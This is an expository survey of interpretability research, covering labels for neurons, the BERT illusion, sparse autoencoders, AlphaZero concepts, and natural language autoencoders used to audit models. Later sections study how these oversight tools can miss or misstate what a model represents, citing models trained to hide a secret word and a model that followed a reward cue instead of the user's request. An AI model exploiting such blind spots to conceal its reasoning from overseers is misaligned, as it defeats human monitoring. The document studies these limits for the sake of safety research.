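Finally, the language model generates a more general label from the three highest-scoring ones, and the method returns the label with the highest score. For one unit, an early round might produce "pool table", later rounds might produce "weightlifting", which activates the unit more, and the last step might produce "physical exercise". On average, about a quarter of the labels that LINE found were missing from the fixed vocabularies used by earlier methods.

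This method is activation maximization over phrases, so it has the same limits as searching over prompts, and it favours whatever activates the unit most. The final step is meant to correct labels that are too specific, but it selects the general label only if that label's pictures activate the unit more than those of the specific labels do. For the unit in the worked example, this kind of search would probably return "contract".

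Zaigrajew and colleagues report that their method reaches an AUC of 0.97 for units of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for three other methods. This AUC compares a unit's activations on generated pictures of the label with its activations on other images. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this version of AUC often fails to detect labels that are too narrow, and they warn that evaluations based on generated inputs have the same problem.

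Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured the correlation between a unit's activation and a model's ratings of how well each photograph matches the label. For the same network, LINE's average correlation was 0.081, the highest of the four methods, but this accounts for less than 1% of the variation in activation. For two networks trained on photographs of places, an older method called Describe-and-Dissect had higher correlations than LINE (0.057 against 0.036 for the ResNet50), although LINE had the higher AUC. The rating model's errors lower all these correlations, so the correlations probably understate how good the labels are. Even so, a label can have an AUC near 1 and still predict little of the unit's activation across ordinary photographs.

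### The interpretability illusion in BERT

A score also depends on where the inputs come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, which represents each sentence as a list of 768 activations. They then looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given unit.

The sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora that most activated unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates, as in "On 15 September 1940", and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear label for the unit, but a different collection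 would have led to a different label for the same unit in the same model.

Annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units and 82% for random directions, but in only 14% of randomly drawn sets. So the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. However, units had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections.

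Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the layout of BERT's activation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space. Suppose activations had only two dimensions and a unit's value was the first coordinate. If Quora's song questions lie at (5, 1) and its maths questions at (2, 4), the song questions activate the unit more strongly. If Wikipedia's dated events lie at (6, −3) and its football reports at (1, −5), the dated events do. The unit would appear to detect songs in one collection and dates in the other, although neither concept grows steadily stronger along the unit's direction.

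Annotators contributed to the illusion too. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another found 23 in 40.

Some directions track the same thing across different collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. Within a single collection, this held for 23% to 30% of word-unit pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, still far more than independent coincidences would produce. Passing a test on one collection therefore supports a label only for that collection, and applying the label more widely requires tests on different kinds of text.

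### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues asked whether a high label score shows that a model has learned the feature. They trained sparse autoencoders on several Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. They used a larger language model to label 100 features per autoencoder and to take the fuzzing test.

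For the larger models, random and trained networks scored similarly. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model new random noise for every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation, and the scores fell almost to chance. The test can therefore give low scores, but a random network isn't enough to produce them.

A little algebra suggests why. Suppose the list of numbers that represents a token is a combination of a few active features,

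x = Dz,

where z is a list of strengths, mostly zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active with the same strengths, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them. Real layers do more than multiply, but in small experiments with random two-layer networks, Heap and colleagues found that this structure survived and sometimes became more pronounced. They leave open which effect explains the result in full-size models.

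The features did differ in kind. To measure how tied a feature is to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated the share pᵢ of its activation that falls on each token i, and then the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A feature that responds only to the token "court" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers combine words into more abstract features. In random models, it generally stayed lower and did not rise this way.

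The labels may still be right despite this result, since "the word 'court'" can be a faithful label for a feature of a random network. But a high average score is no evidence that training produced the features or that the model computes anything interesting with them. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and the smallest models did score higher when trained. They recommend routinely running the same test on a random network for comparison.

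### Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero

All of these methods need a describer who already has a concept that fits the feature. A network that outperforms people may use concepts nobody has named. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero is a good place to look for such concepts because it learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its activations for new concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

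AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it preferred with lines it considered and rejected. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a rejected one, they looked for the direction v that solves

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ for every t,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimizing it makes most entries zero. The result is a direction along which the preferred plan always scores at least as high as the alternatives. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

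Many of these directions are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this training worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested novelty by checking whether a combination of patterns from AlphaZero's own games reproduced v more accurately than a combination of patterns from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

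AlphaZero's network encoded both sets of games, so a pattern that passes the filter is "novel" only in the sense of being poorly represented in human play under that encoding. A human player could still know the idea but seldom use it.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

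| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, it gave up its queen (nine points by the usual count) for a knight and a bishop (six points together). White stands better after this trade only because the enemy pawn has moved, and would otherwise be losing. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term goals, but admit that their descriptions may not fully capture it. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

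Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Each phase had only about four puzzles per concept, so the result for any one concept is weak evidence. If a grandmaster had a 25% chance of solving each puzzle both before and after, luck alone would produce an apparent improvement on about a third of the concepts. The observed 8 of 13 is better than that, and Schut and colleagues report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept was statistically significant.

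It is less certain whether the grandmasters learned the concepts or just learned to expect strange answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but consider it less likely for players who routinely look for unobvious moves. They compared the concept's positions with random ones when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not when they taught the grandmasters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that top players can learn something from AlphaZero's choices, but weaker evidence that they learned these 13 directions.

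### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, conclude from cases like this that interpretability needs new words, or neologisms. They start from the premise that machines' concepts differ from people's, even where the two seem the same. A familiar label hides the difference. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit whose activation followed the sentiment of a text fairly well, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept something like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they have yet to discover.

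A new word also lets people refer to a complicated concept without repeating a paragraph of explanation. They can combine the word with others, as "house" is combined in "houseboat" and "courthouse". To stay in use, the word has to be general enough to come up often and specific enough to be informative. Hewitt and colleagues think these requirements would lead researchers to avoid both circuit diagrams too detailed to use and summaries too vague to help.

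They tried the idea on a language model by adding new words to its vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent those words. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. A third stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, and putting it in a prompt helped show what kind of answer the model rates highly.

The obvious objection is that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this and defend new words as more practical. The worked example supports the objection in one respect: "legal language" was a bad label because the describer saw only the strongest passages, and "conditions and exceptions" was available all along. Coining a word for the unit would have avoided a false claim but explained nothing. Hewitt and colleagues say themselves that being able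 to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. A new word is most useful when someone can also teach what it means, through examples like the grandmasters' puzzles or through a longer description. (Some newer methods write whole paragraphs about a model's activations.)

### Could capable systems converge on human concepts?

New words would matter less if networks came to use the same concepts as people. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that as vision models and language models grow, they increasingly agree about which things are similar, although one kind learns from pictures and the other from text. A natural explanation is that the world has structure that any system must somehow represent to predict well. For example, objects persist,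 animals come in species and causes precede effects. People learned from the same world, so they should have arrived at much the same concepts.

Chess provides supporting evidence. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game and its training didn't reward playing like a person. Many of these concepts emerged at about the same stage of training as its knowledge of openings. If the game makes certain ideas useful, both people and a self-taught machine will find them. On this view, Schut and colleagues found concepts that people hadn't reached yet, which would explain the grandmasters' progress.

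But networks trained on similar photographs probably share many non-robust features, which make them more like each other without making them more like people. Similarity scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), randomly initialized language models had an average similarity of 0.864, while trained ones averaged 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore came from the shared architecture, and training made the models less alike. The paper concludes that language models share a representation of their inputs but differ in how they reason about them.

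Even if the distances between activations matched perfectly across two networks, their units could still have different meanings. If a network's activations are points in space, rotating them all together keeps every distance the same but changes what each unit responds to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that there is no consensus about what the shared representation would be. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), without a stricter account of what a representation is about, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. For example, if every cow stood on grass, two networks that respond to grass would seem to agree about cows.

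Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones, and they describe the deeper representations as alien. Low accuracy doesn't by itself show that an alien concept has replaced the human one. The deeper layers might instead discard information that is no longer needed to choose a move, or store it in a form that the detector cannot read.

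Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people, because such machines can do things people don't yet know how to do. But people may still be able to understand those things, since the grandmasters improved by studying moves they could not have found themselves. Convergence is most plausible for the broad structure of a domain, where human concepts already work well, and least plausible for fine patterns that help prediction but people cannot perceive, and for strategies that require more calculation than a person can do.

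### Learnable or beyond human grasp

A feature without a name may be one that people could learn, or one that no person could use. Successfully teaching it to people would show that they can learn it. The best test would give two groups the same number of examples from the same strong system. One group would see examples of the concept, and the other would see unrelated puzzles of similar difficulty. If only the first group improved on new examples of the concept, general alertness could not explain the gain. The test would also need far more data than the chess study had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 47% for a single concept, researchers would need about 70 puzzles before the lessons and 70 after, instead of four.

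Learners can improve even if they pick up only part of a concept. A grandmaster who learned only to look for quiet, slow moves would solve some of AlphaZero's puzzles, much as "legal language" predicts some of a unit's activity. To detect this, researchers would have to include positions where the simple rule and the full concept recommend different moves. They could also teach the concept to several people separately and check whether those people agree about new cases. If they do, a new word for the concept would have a shared meaning.

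People's failure to learn a concept is much harder to interpret. The direction researchers extracted may be noise, so they first need evidence that the network uses it, such as a test showing that changing it alters the network's play in the expected way. The lessons may also be too short or the examples badly chosen. The evidence for a human limit would be stronger if people stopped improving under several teaching methods while an artificial student kept improving on the same examples.

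Even then, the obstacle may be eyesight or memory. A person who cannot see a faint texture might recognize it once software increases the contrast, and a person who cannot keep track of 30 interacting pieces might follow the idea if a program displays the intermediate results. A feature would be a good candidate for being beyond human understanding only if people still could not predict it with such aids, and a better teaching method could always prove that judgment wrong.

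## Fluent descriptions of a language model's activations

A paragraph can include details that a label of two or three words leaves out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presents a way to train a language model to write paragraphs about another model's activations. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed this system, called a natural language autoencoder, and have used it to audit Claude models before release. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. A sparse autoencoder compresses activations into a short list of active features, while a natural language autoencoder compresses them into a few short paragraphs of English. Each description covers the full list of activations at one token instead of a single unit.

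### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Let h be the activation of the target model (the model under study) at one token, taken from a layer somewhat past the middle and scaled to length 1. The system then works in four steps:

1. The computer inserts h into a fixed prompt, in the place where the numbers representing a word would normally go.
2. A copy of the target model, the verbalizer, reads this prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
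3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only z. It stops at the layer that h came from, and a learned adjustment turns its activation at the last token into a guess R(z) at the original activation.
4. The computer measures how far R(z) is from h and uses the error to train both copies.

The loss is the average squared error,

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

over many activations h and the descriptions z that the verbalizer writes for them. The reconstruction score compares this error with the error of always guessing the average activation h̄:

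score = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖².

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the text helps no more than knowing the average.

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent, but gradients can't pass through the separate tokens that the verbalizer writes, so the verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation h, and each description z receives a reward of −‖h − R(z)‖², where R(z) is the reconstructed activation. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used eight descriptions per activation and 500 rounds of this training for Qwen3-8B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed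 a day and a half on 16 high-end processors to raise the score from 0.38 to 0.71 for the larger Gemma-3-27B.

### Where the readable English comes from

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss does not require z to be English or to relate to what h represents. A plain copy of the target model has never been given an activation in place of a word, so at first it produces nonsense. In some early runs that started from such a copy, the text became garbled while the score rose.

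They now train both copies on summaries first. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. One text about arrests at the Korean court in 1519 breaks off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's summary mentions the unfinished name, the formal style of a chronicle and the move to the next day's events. The verbalizer learns to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and joint training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer keeps the style of the summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, throughout joint training.

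Claude is given the text but not the activation, so its summaries are informed guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases into the system.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting far from this start. In its usual form, it changes the reward to

−‖h − R(z)‖² − β log[V(z|h) / V₀(z|h)],

where V(z|h) is the probability that the current verbalizer writes z for the activation h, and V₀(z|h) is the probability before joint training. For a fixed reconstructor, the best verbalizer is then

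V(z|h) ∝ V₀(z|h) · exp(−‖h − R(z)‖²/β).

This is the same tilted distribution as in energy-guided sampling, with V₀ as the prior in place of natural images. V₀ is a model's imitation of another model's guesses about what a third model would be processing. It favours fluent, sensible text, but it favours true text only as far as those guesses were true. It slows the drift without stopping it, since the quality of the writing declined steadily during joint training.

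### Starting from false descriptions

If readability comes from the summaries, training on false summaries should produce a system that writes readable falsehoods. Zhang and Turner tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, in an experiment reported in Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They changed only the initial training descriptions, replacing the usual ones with false ones, and had a language model judge the claims each system then made.

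| | Usual start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Final reconstruction score | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after the initial training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The scores are nearly equal, although one system made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Joint training made the false-start system slightly more truthful and the ordinary one much less truthful. The percentages depend on the judging model, whose accuracy is uncertain, but the same model judged both systems, so its errors are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. The fall from 21% to 7.6% may not be typical, since the rate of false claims in the Claude systems was substantial but stayed roughly flat during joint training.

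False text can carry information if its errors are consistent. Suppose a verbalizer calls every recipe a car manual and every car manual a recipe. The reconstructor can learn to treat "car manual" as a sign of a recipe and rebuild the activation as well as it could from accurate text.

Denamganaï turns this idea into a proof. Let σ be any rule that exchanges texts one for one, such as the swap of recipes and car manuals. Apply σ to everything the verbalizer V writes, and let the new reconstructor undo σ before reading:

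V′(h) = σ(V(h)) and R′(z) = R(σ⁻¹(z)).

The two changes cancel:

R′(V′(h)) = R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

The reconstructions and every score computed from them are the same as before, but someone who takes the new descriptions at face value now believes that the model was processing a car manual. Even the highest reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

Šekrst and Geld reach the same conclusion without the algebra. They argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text is enough to identify the activation. Similarly, a library's shelf mark can identify a book without describing its contents. They also compare the descriptions to people's accounts of their own motives, which can be sincere and still differ from what caused their behaviour.

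The proof shows that a misleading system can get a perfect score, but it doesn't show how often training produces one. Denamganaï grants that high scores and truthful descriptions may still tend to go together in practice. The penalty for drifting also discourages a wholesale swap, because a verbalizer that started from accurate summaries would at first rarely call a recipe a car manual. But the penalty gives no such protection if the initial summaries were wrong.

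### Signs that truth counts for something

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only a little, so the information lies mostly in the meaning of the text rather than in odd word choices. The test would miss the recipe swap, though, because "vehicle handbook" works just as well as "car manual" for a reconstructor that has learned the swap.

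Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time. Removing a true claim about the input text raised the reconstruction error more than removing a false one did. Among the false claims, those related to the topic mattered more than unrelated ones. So in the systems that training produced, truth and usefulness for reconstruction overlap to some degree. But the pattern holds only on average and is noisy for individual texts, and they consider the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim.

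A related test in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reverses a claim instead of deleting it and measures how far the reconstruction falls on the scale

(cos(R(z), h) − floor) / (1 − floor),

where cos is the cosine similarity and the floor is its chance level. A large drop shows that the reconstructor used the claim. It doesn't show that the claim was true, and the paper discusses a case in which the reconstruction depends on wording whose content is false.

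The Claude verbalizers were right more often about the theme of a text than about names or details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes and repeated claims and distrust single details. These rules of thumb come from claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. It is unknown whether they also hold for claims about what the model is planning, and a biased verbalizer could repeat the same mistake at every token.

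A further kind of evidence comes from editing the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, the description suggested that the model planned to finish with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference

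Δ = R(edited) − R(original).

They then pushed the model's own activation in this direction,

h_new = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with a mouse or a house. Some of the other endings were incoherent, and replacing the activation outright with R(edited) had no effect on this model.

A strong enough push towards "mouse" might produce a mouse even in a model that had never planned on a rabbit. In a second experiment, the edit did not name the new answer. Claude Opus 4.6 learned from its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. The user asked for an odd number, but the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty, and pushed the activation to match at a single token, which made odd answers much more common. A push in a random direction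 had less effect. The model's behaviour here was fragile, however, and did not recur in the public version.

These results are good evidence that the reconstructor turns words into directions with roughly the same meaning for the target model. They are weaker evidence that the original description was right. To test that, researchers could apply the same push where the description mentions no rabbit. If the mouse appeared just as often, the edit's success would not depend on the verbalizer's reading of the plan.

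### Recognizing a conversation and rejecting a false account of it

Someone who uses these descriptions to oversee a model needs to distinguish a true account of the model from a false one that sounds equally likely. Training does not require this distinction, because it compares each reconstruction with a single activation and not with a rival account. Denamganaï therefore expected the descriptions to reveal which conversation an activation came from but to be of little use for ruling out false accounts of that conversation.

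The test used about 95 conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short, true accounts of things such as what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for example replacing "reality-shifting" with "time-travelling". A second language model, the judge, read either the transcript or the autoencoder's description and picked the account that fitted best. The score is the share of false accounts ranked below the true one, with ties counting as half, so random guessing gives 0.5.

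The false versions share quirks that can give the true account away. Denamganaï measured this by having the judge read evidence from a different conversation, and then calculated

gain = (score − score with the wrong evidence) / (1 − score with the wrong evidence).

The results for Qwen were as follows.

| | Judge reads the transcript | Judge reads the description |
|---|---|---|
| True account against accounts of other conversations | 0.970 | 0.857 |
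| True account against altered versions of itself | 0.999 | 0.615 |
| The same, with the wrong conversation's evidence | 0.603 | 0.563 |
| Gain against altered versions | 99.7% | 12% |

For Gemma, the gain from the descriptions was about 26%. Rewording the true account hardly changed these gains, so the judge was detecting a little real content in the descriptions. The result for the transcript was near-perfect partly because Denamganaï kept only false versions that a model reading the transcript had rejected. But even a small program that checks whether one text implies another gained 63% from the transcript, and it had no significant gain from Qwen's descriptions.

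Private codes do not seem to explain why the systems failed to separate true accounts from false ones. Gemma's reconstructor had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, but it used Qwen's descriptions about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. Gemma's descriptions did suit its own reconstructor better in one version of the test, but both systems failed.

Earlier results fit this pattern. Denamganaï reports that Chalnev independently developed a similar autoencoder and found that its descriptions could pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear classifiers, which read the activation directly, were better at identifying the kind of input it came from.

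In this test, the missing details may never have been in the activation. It came from a single token near the end of the conversation. A linear probe, a simple program trained to read information directly from activations, gained only 17% from it, and that gain fell to an insignificant 5% when the true account was reworded.

### The hint experiment

Denamganaï's second experiment concerns something that the activation does contain. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, first without help and then with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion or a piece of grading code that revealed the answer. The judge had to decide whether the hint had caused the answer. If the model picks B without a hint but switches to D when given a hint for D, the hint caused the answer. If it is given a hint for B instead and still picks B, the hint changed nothing. The model gives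 the hinted letter in both cases, so they can be distinguished only by its answer without a hint.

A judge that knows the subject can cheat by attributing the model's answer to the hint whenever the hinted option is wrong. This rule scores 0.82 on one set of questions, because hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, whereas the model's own answers were usually right. Denamganaï therefore also scored the judges on questions where every hint was wrong, which makes the rule useless.

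Linear probes trained on the activations distinguished the two cases with scores of 0.73 and 0.72 on Qwen's two sets of questions, and 0.87 and 0.76 on Gemma's. The probe scored 0.84 on a set of Qwen's questions where the trick could not help. But none of Qwen's 465 descriptions or Gemma's 630 mentioned a hint. They covered the question, its topic and the moment of answering. No judge that read the descriptions gained more than 8%.

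This can happen because the loss weights each piece of information by its share of the variation in the activations, regardless of its importance to a human overseer. If the direction that encodes the hint's influence accounts for 0.5% of the variation, leaving it out lowers the score by at most 0.005, and the verbalizer may score higher by using its limited tokens to describe the topic. A description can therefore omit a fact the overseer needs even when every sentence in it is accurate.

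The probe had an advantage because it trained on labelled examples of this exact question, while the verbalizer received no question. Denamganaï also read the activation at only one position, the one of nine where the probe worked best, and descriptions at other tokens may have mentioned the hint. The experiment covers two fairly small models and one kind of hidden fact, but it is still the clearest case so far of a description leaving out information that is in the activation.

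Two other ways of putting activations into words did no better. The logit lens treats an activation as if it came from the model's last layer and lists the words it would make most likely. An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations. Neither gave the judges a gain of more than 5%. But the oracle received only the request "Describe this text" and worked on a layer it had not trained on, so the result is weak evidence of what oracles can do when asked directly about the hint.

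Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles to answer direct questions and found that simple changes to a question's wording shifted the oracles' accuracy by up to ten percentage points. The question itself could also suggest a false answer. An autoencoder's description isn't prompted by a question, so a surprising claim in it is stronger evidence.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can add facts from its own knowledge. If it recognizes from an activation that the text is about Japan, it can add that the currency is the yen, whether or not the target model was representing the yen. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem in two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model that has had no extra training for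 the task, and latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations.

They first repeated an earlier benchmark that asks for facts such as a country's currency. LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The same model also scored 64% when it read the input text instead of the activations. The benchmark therefore could not show that LIT had learned anything from the activations beyond what the text contained.

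For a stricter test, they trained the target model on biographies of invented people. In one version, the facts matched the names, so a person with a name common in some country usually came from there. In another, they shuffled the facts, and in a third, they made up both the names and the facts. The table gives the accuracy for country of origin.

| Facts the target model had learned | Model that reads only the text | Patchscopes | LIT |
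|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The target model had learned the made-up facts, but neither verbalizer reported any of them. With the shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. Li and colleagues also taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer and not to the target. A faithful verbalizer would then have scored zero. Depending on the attribute, LIT scored between 12% and 45% and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Patchscopes gets credit if any of its many outputs contains the answer, which inflates its scores, but none of either verbalizer's correct answers could have come from the target model.

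This study did not include natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that their verbalizer has less opportunity to add its own inferences because it receives a single activation rather than the whole text. But the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model and shares its knowledge, so it is hard to tell which parts of a description come from the activation and which the verbalizer inferred.

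The descriptions also rely heavily on the input. Denamganaï cites work by Anurin, who found that the publicly released autoencoders largely summarize the input. A different model's reconstructor could still use their descriptions, though it lost roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from joint training. Much of the score must therefore come from content that any model would extract from the text. The descriptions also contained many invented quotations. Joint training raised the score but did not make the descriptions consistently better at revealing behaviours that researchers had planted in a model.

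WorkspaceBench, which Denamganaï also reports on, tests whether descriptions include the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. To complete "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is", a model presumably has to identify the element as iron, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The descriptions often included such steps, which counts in their favour, but nearly all of them also included a claim that the context contradicted. A language model that read only the prompts also did well, because the designers had worked out many of the steps from the prompts.

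Better evidence that the descriptions draw on the activation comes from activations that no single text produced. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, did arithmetic on activations for analogies such as

king − man + woman ≈ queen,

and had verbalizers describe the result. At the best token position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, depending on the model, and hardly any named the subtracted word. Some added words might suggest the answer by themselves. When the researchers kept only the analogies where the activation of one added word ("woman" in the example) never led to the answer, the rate was still 77% to 82%.

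Blasi Núñez and colleagues also used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's activation on the same prompt. For most of the altered models, descriptions of the difference revealed the word. The prompt did not contain the secret, and the verbalizer had trained only on the original model, so neither the prompt nor the verbalizer's own knowledge explains the result well. The method differs from the one that failed for Li and colleagues, because subtraction removes most of what the two models share and leaves the secret as a large part of what remains. A description of an ordinary activation might omit the secret as easily as the hint.

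*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* takes a similar approach with facts that a model may have inferred without being trained to state them. One test uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages and checks whether the descriptions reveal each writer's native language, which is known from records. A language model could also guess the native language from the essay alone, so only accuracy beyond that guess would show what the activation adds.

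### Repairing the reward

A simple repair would reward true claims directly. If g(z) is the share of names and numbers in a description that also occur in the input, the reward becomes

−‖h − R(z)‖² + μ · g(z),

where μ sets the weight of accuracy. This should reduce invented quotations, but it covers only claims that a person could check by reading the input. It would also push the verbalizer further towards summarizing, and it does nothing for claims about plans or motives.

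Denamganaï proposes training the system to separate true accounts from false ones. Let S(c, z) measure how well an account c fits the description z. The extra loss is

max(0, γ − S(true account, z) + S(best-fitting false account, z)),

where γ is the margin by which the true account should win. With a margin of 0.2 and fits of 0.60 and 0.55, the loss is 0.15, and it reaches zero once the true account leads by 0.2. A description then has to include details that rule out close alternatives, which reconstruction alone never demands. Nobody has yet reported training a system this way.

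True accounts to train a verbalizer on are hard to find. A transcript provides many facts, but they are all about the transcript. To get facts about the model's processing, researchers have to create them, for instance by comparing runs with and without a hint or by pushing the activations towards a known state while leaving the text unchanged. The verbalizer might then learn to report only the kinds of fact it was trained on. Some evidence suggests it can learn more widely, since further training on differences between activations helped Blasi Núñez and colleagues' verbalizers recover secret words from models they had not been trained on. But those secrets were all single words, and a plan to deceive someone may leave quite different traces.

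Other changes affect only how well the descriptions read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a logarithm to the error in the reward to limit the influence of a few extreme activations. In informal tests, removing the logarithm slowed training but gave clearer and more coherent text at the same reconstruction score. This change alone could make the descriptions more convincing without making them truer.

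*Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes changing the target model instead. Extra training makes the relevant information easier to decode from the model's activations, and the paper measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. As with robust training for image networks, the explanations may be faithful only to the retrained model.

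## Whether natural-looking explanations weaken oversight

Anthropic audits its models with natural language autoencoders, even though their descriptions can leave out facts that the activations contain. The worry that such omissions weaken oversight rests on four premises:

1. People who oversee AI systems rely on readable explanations.
2. The constraints that make explanations readable remove some of what the network uses.
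3. What the constraints remove sometimes affects behaviour that matters.
4. Other checks do not reliably catch it.

If all four are true, overseers will sometimes miss dangerous behaviour and have no sign that they missed it. They might still be better off with the explanations than without them. The explanations would make oversight worse overall only if they also gave false reassurance or took time away from better checks.

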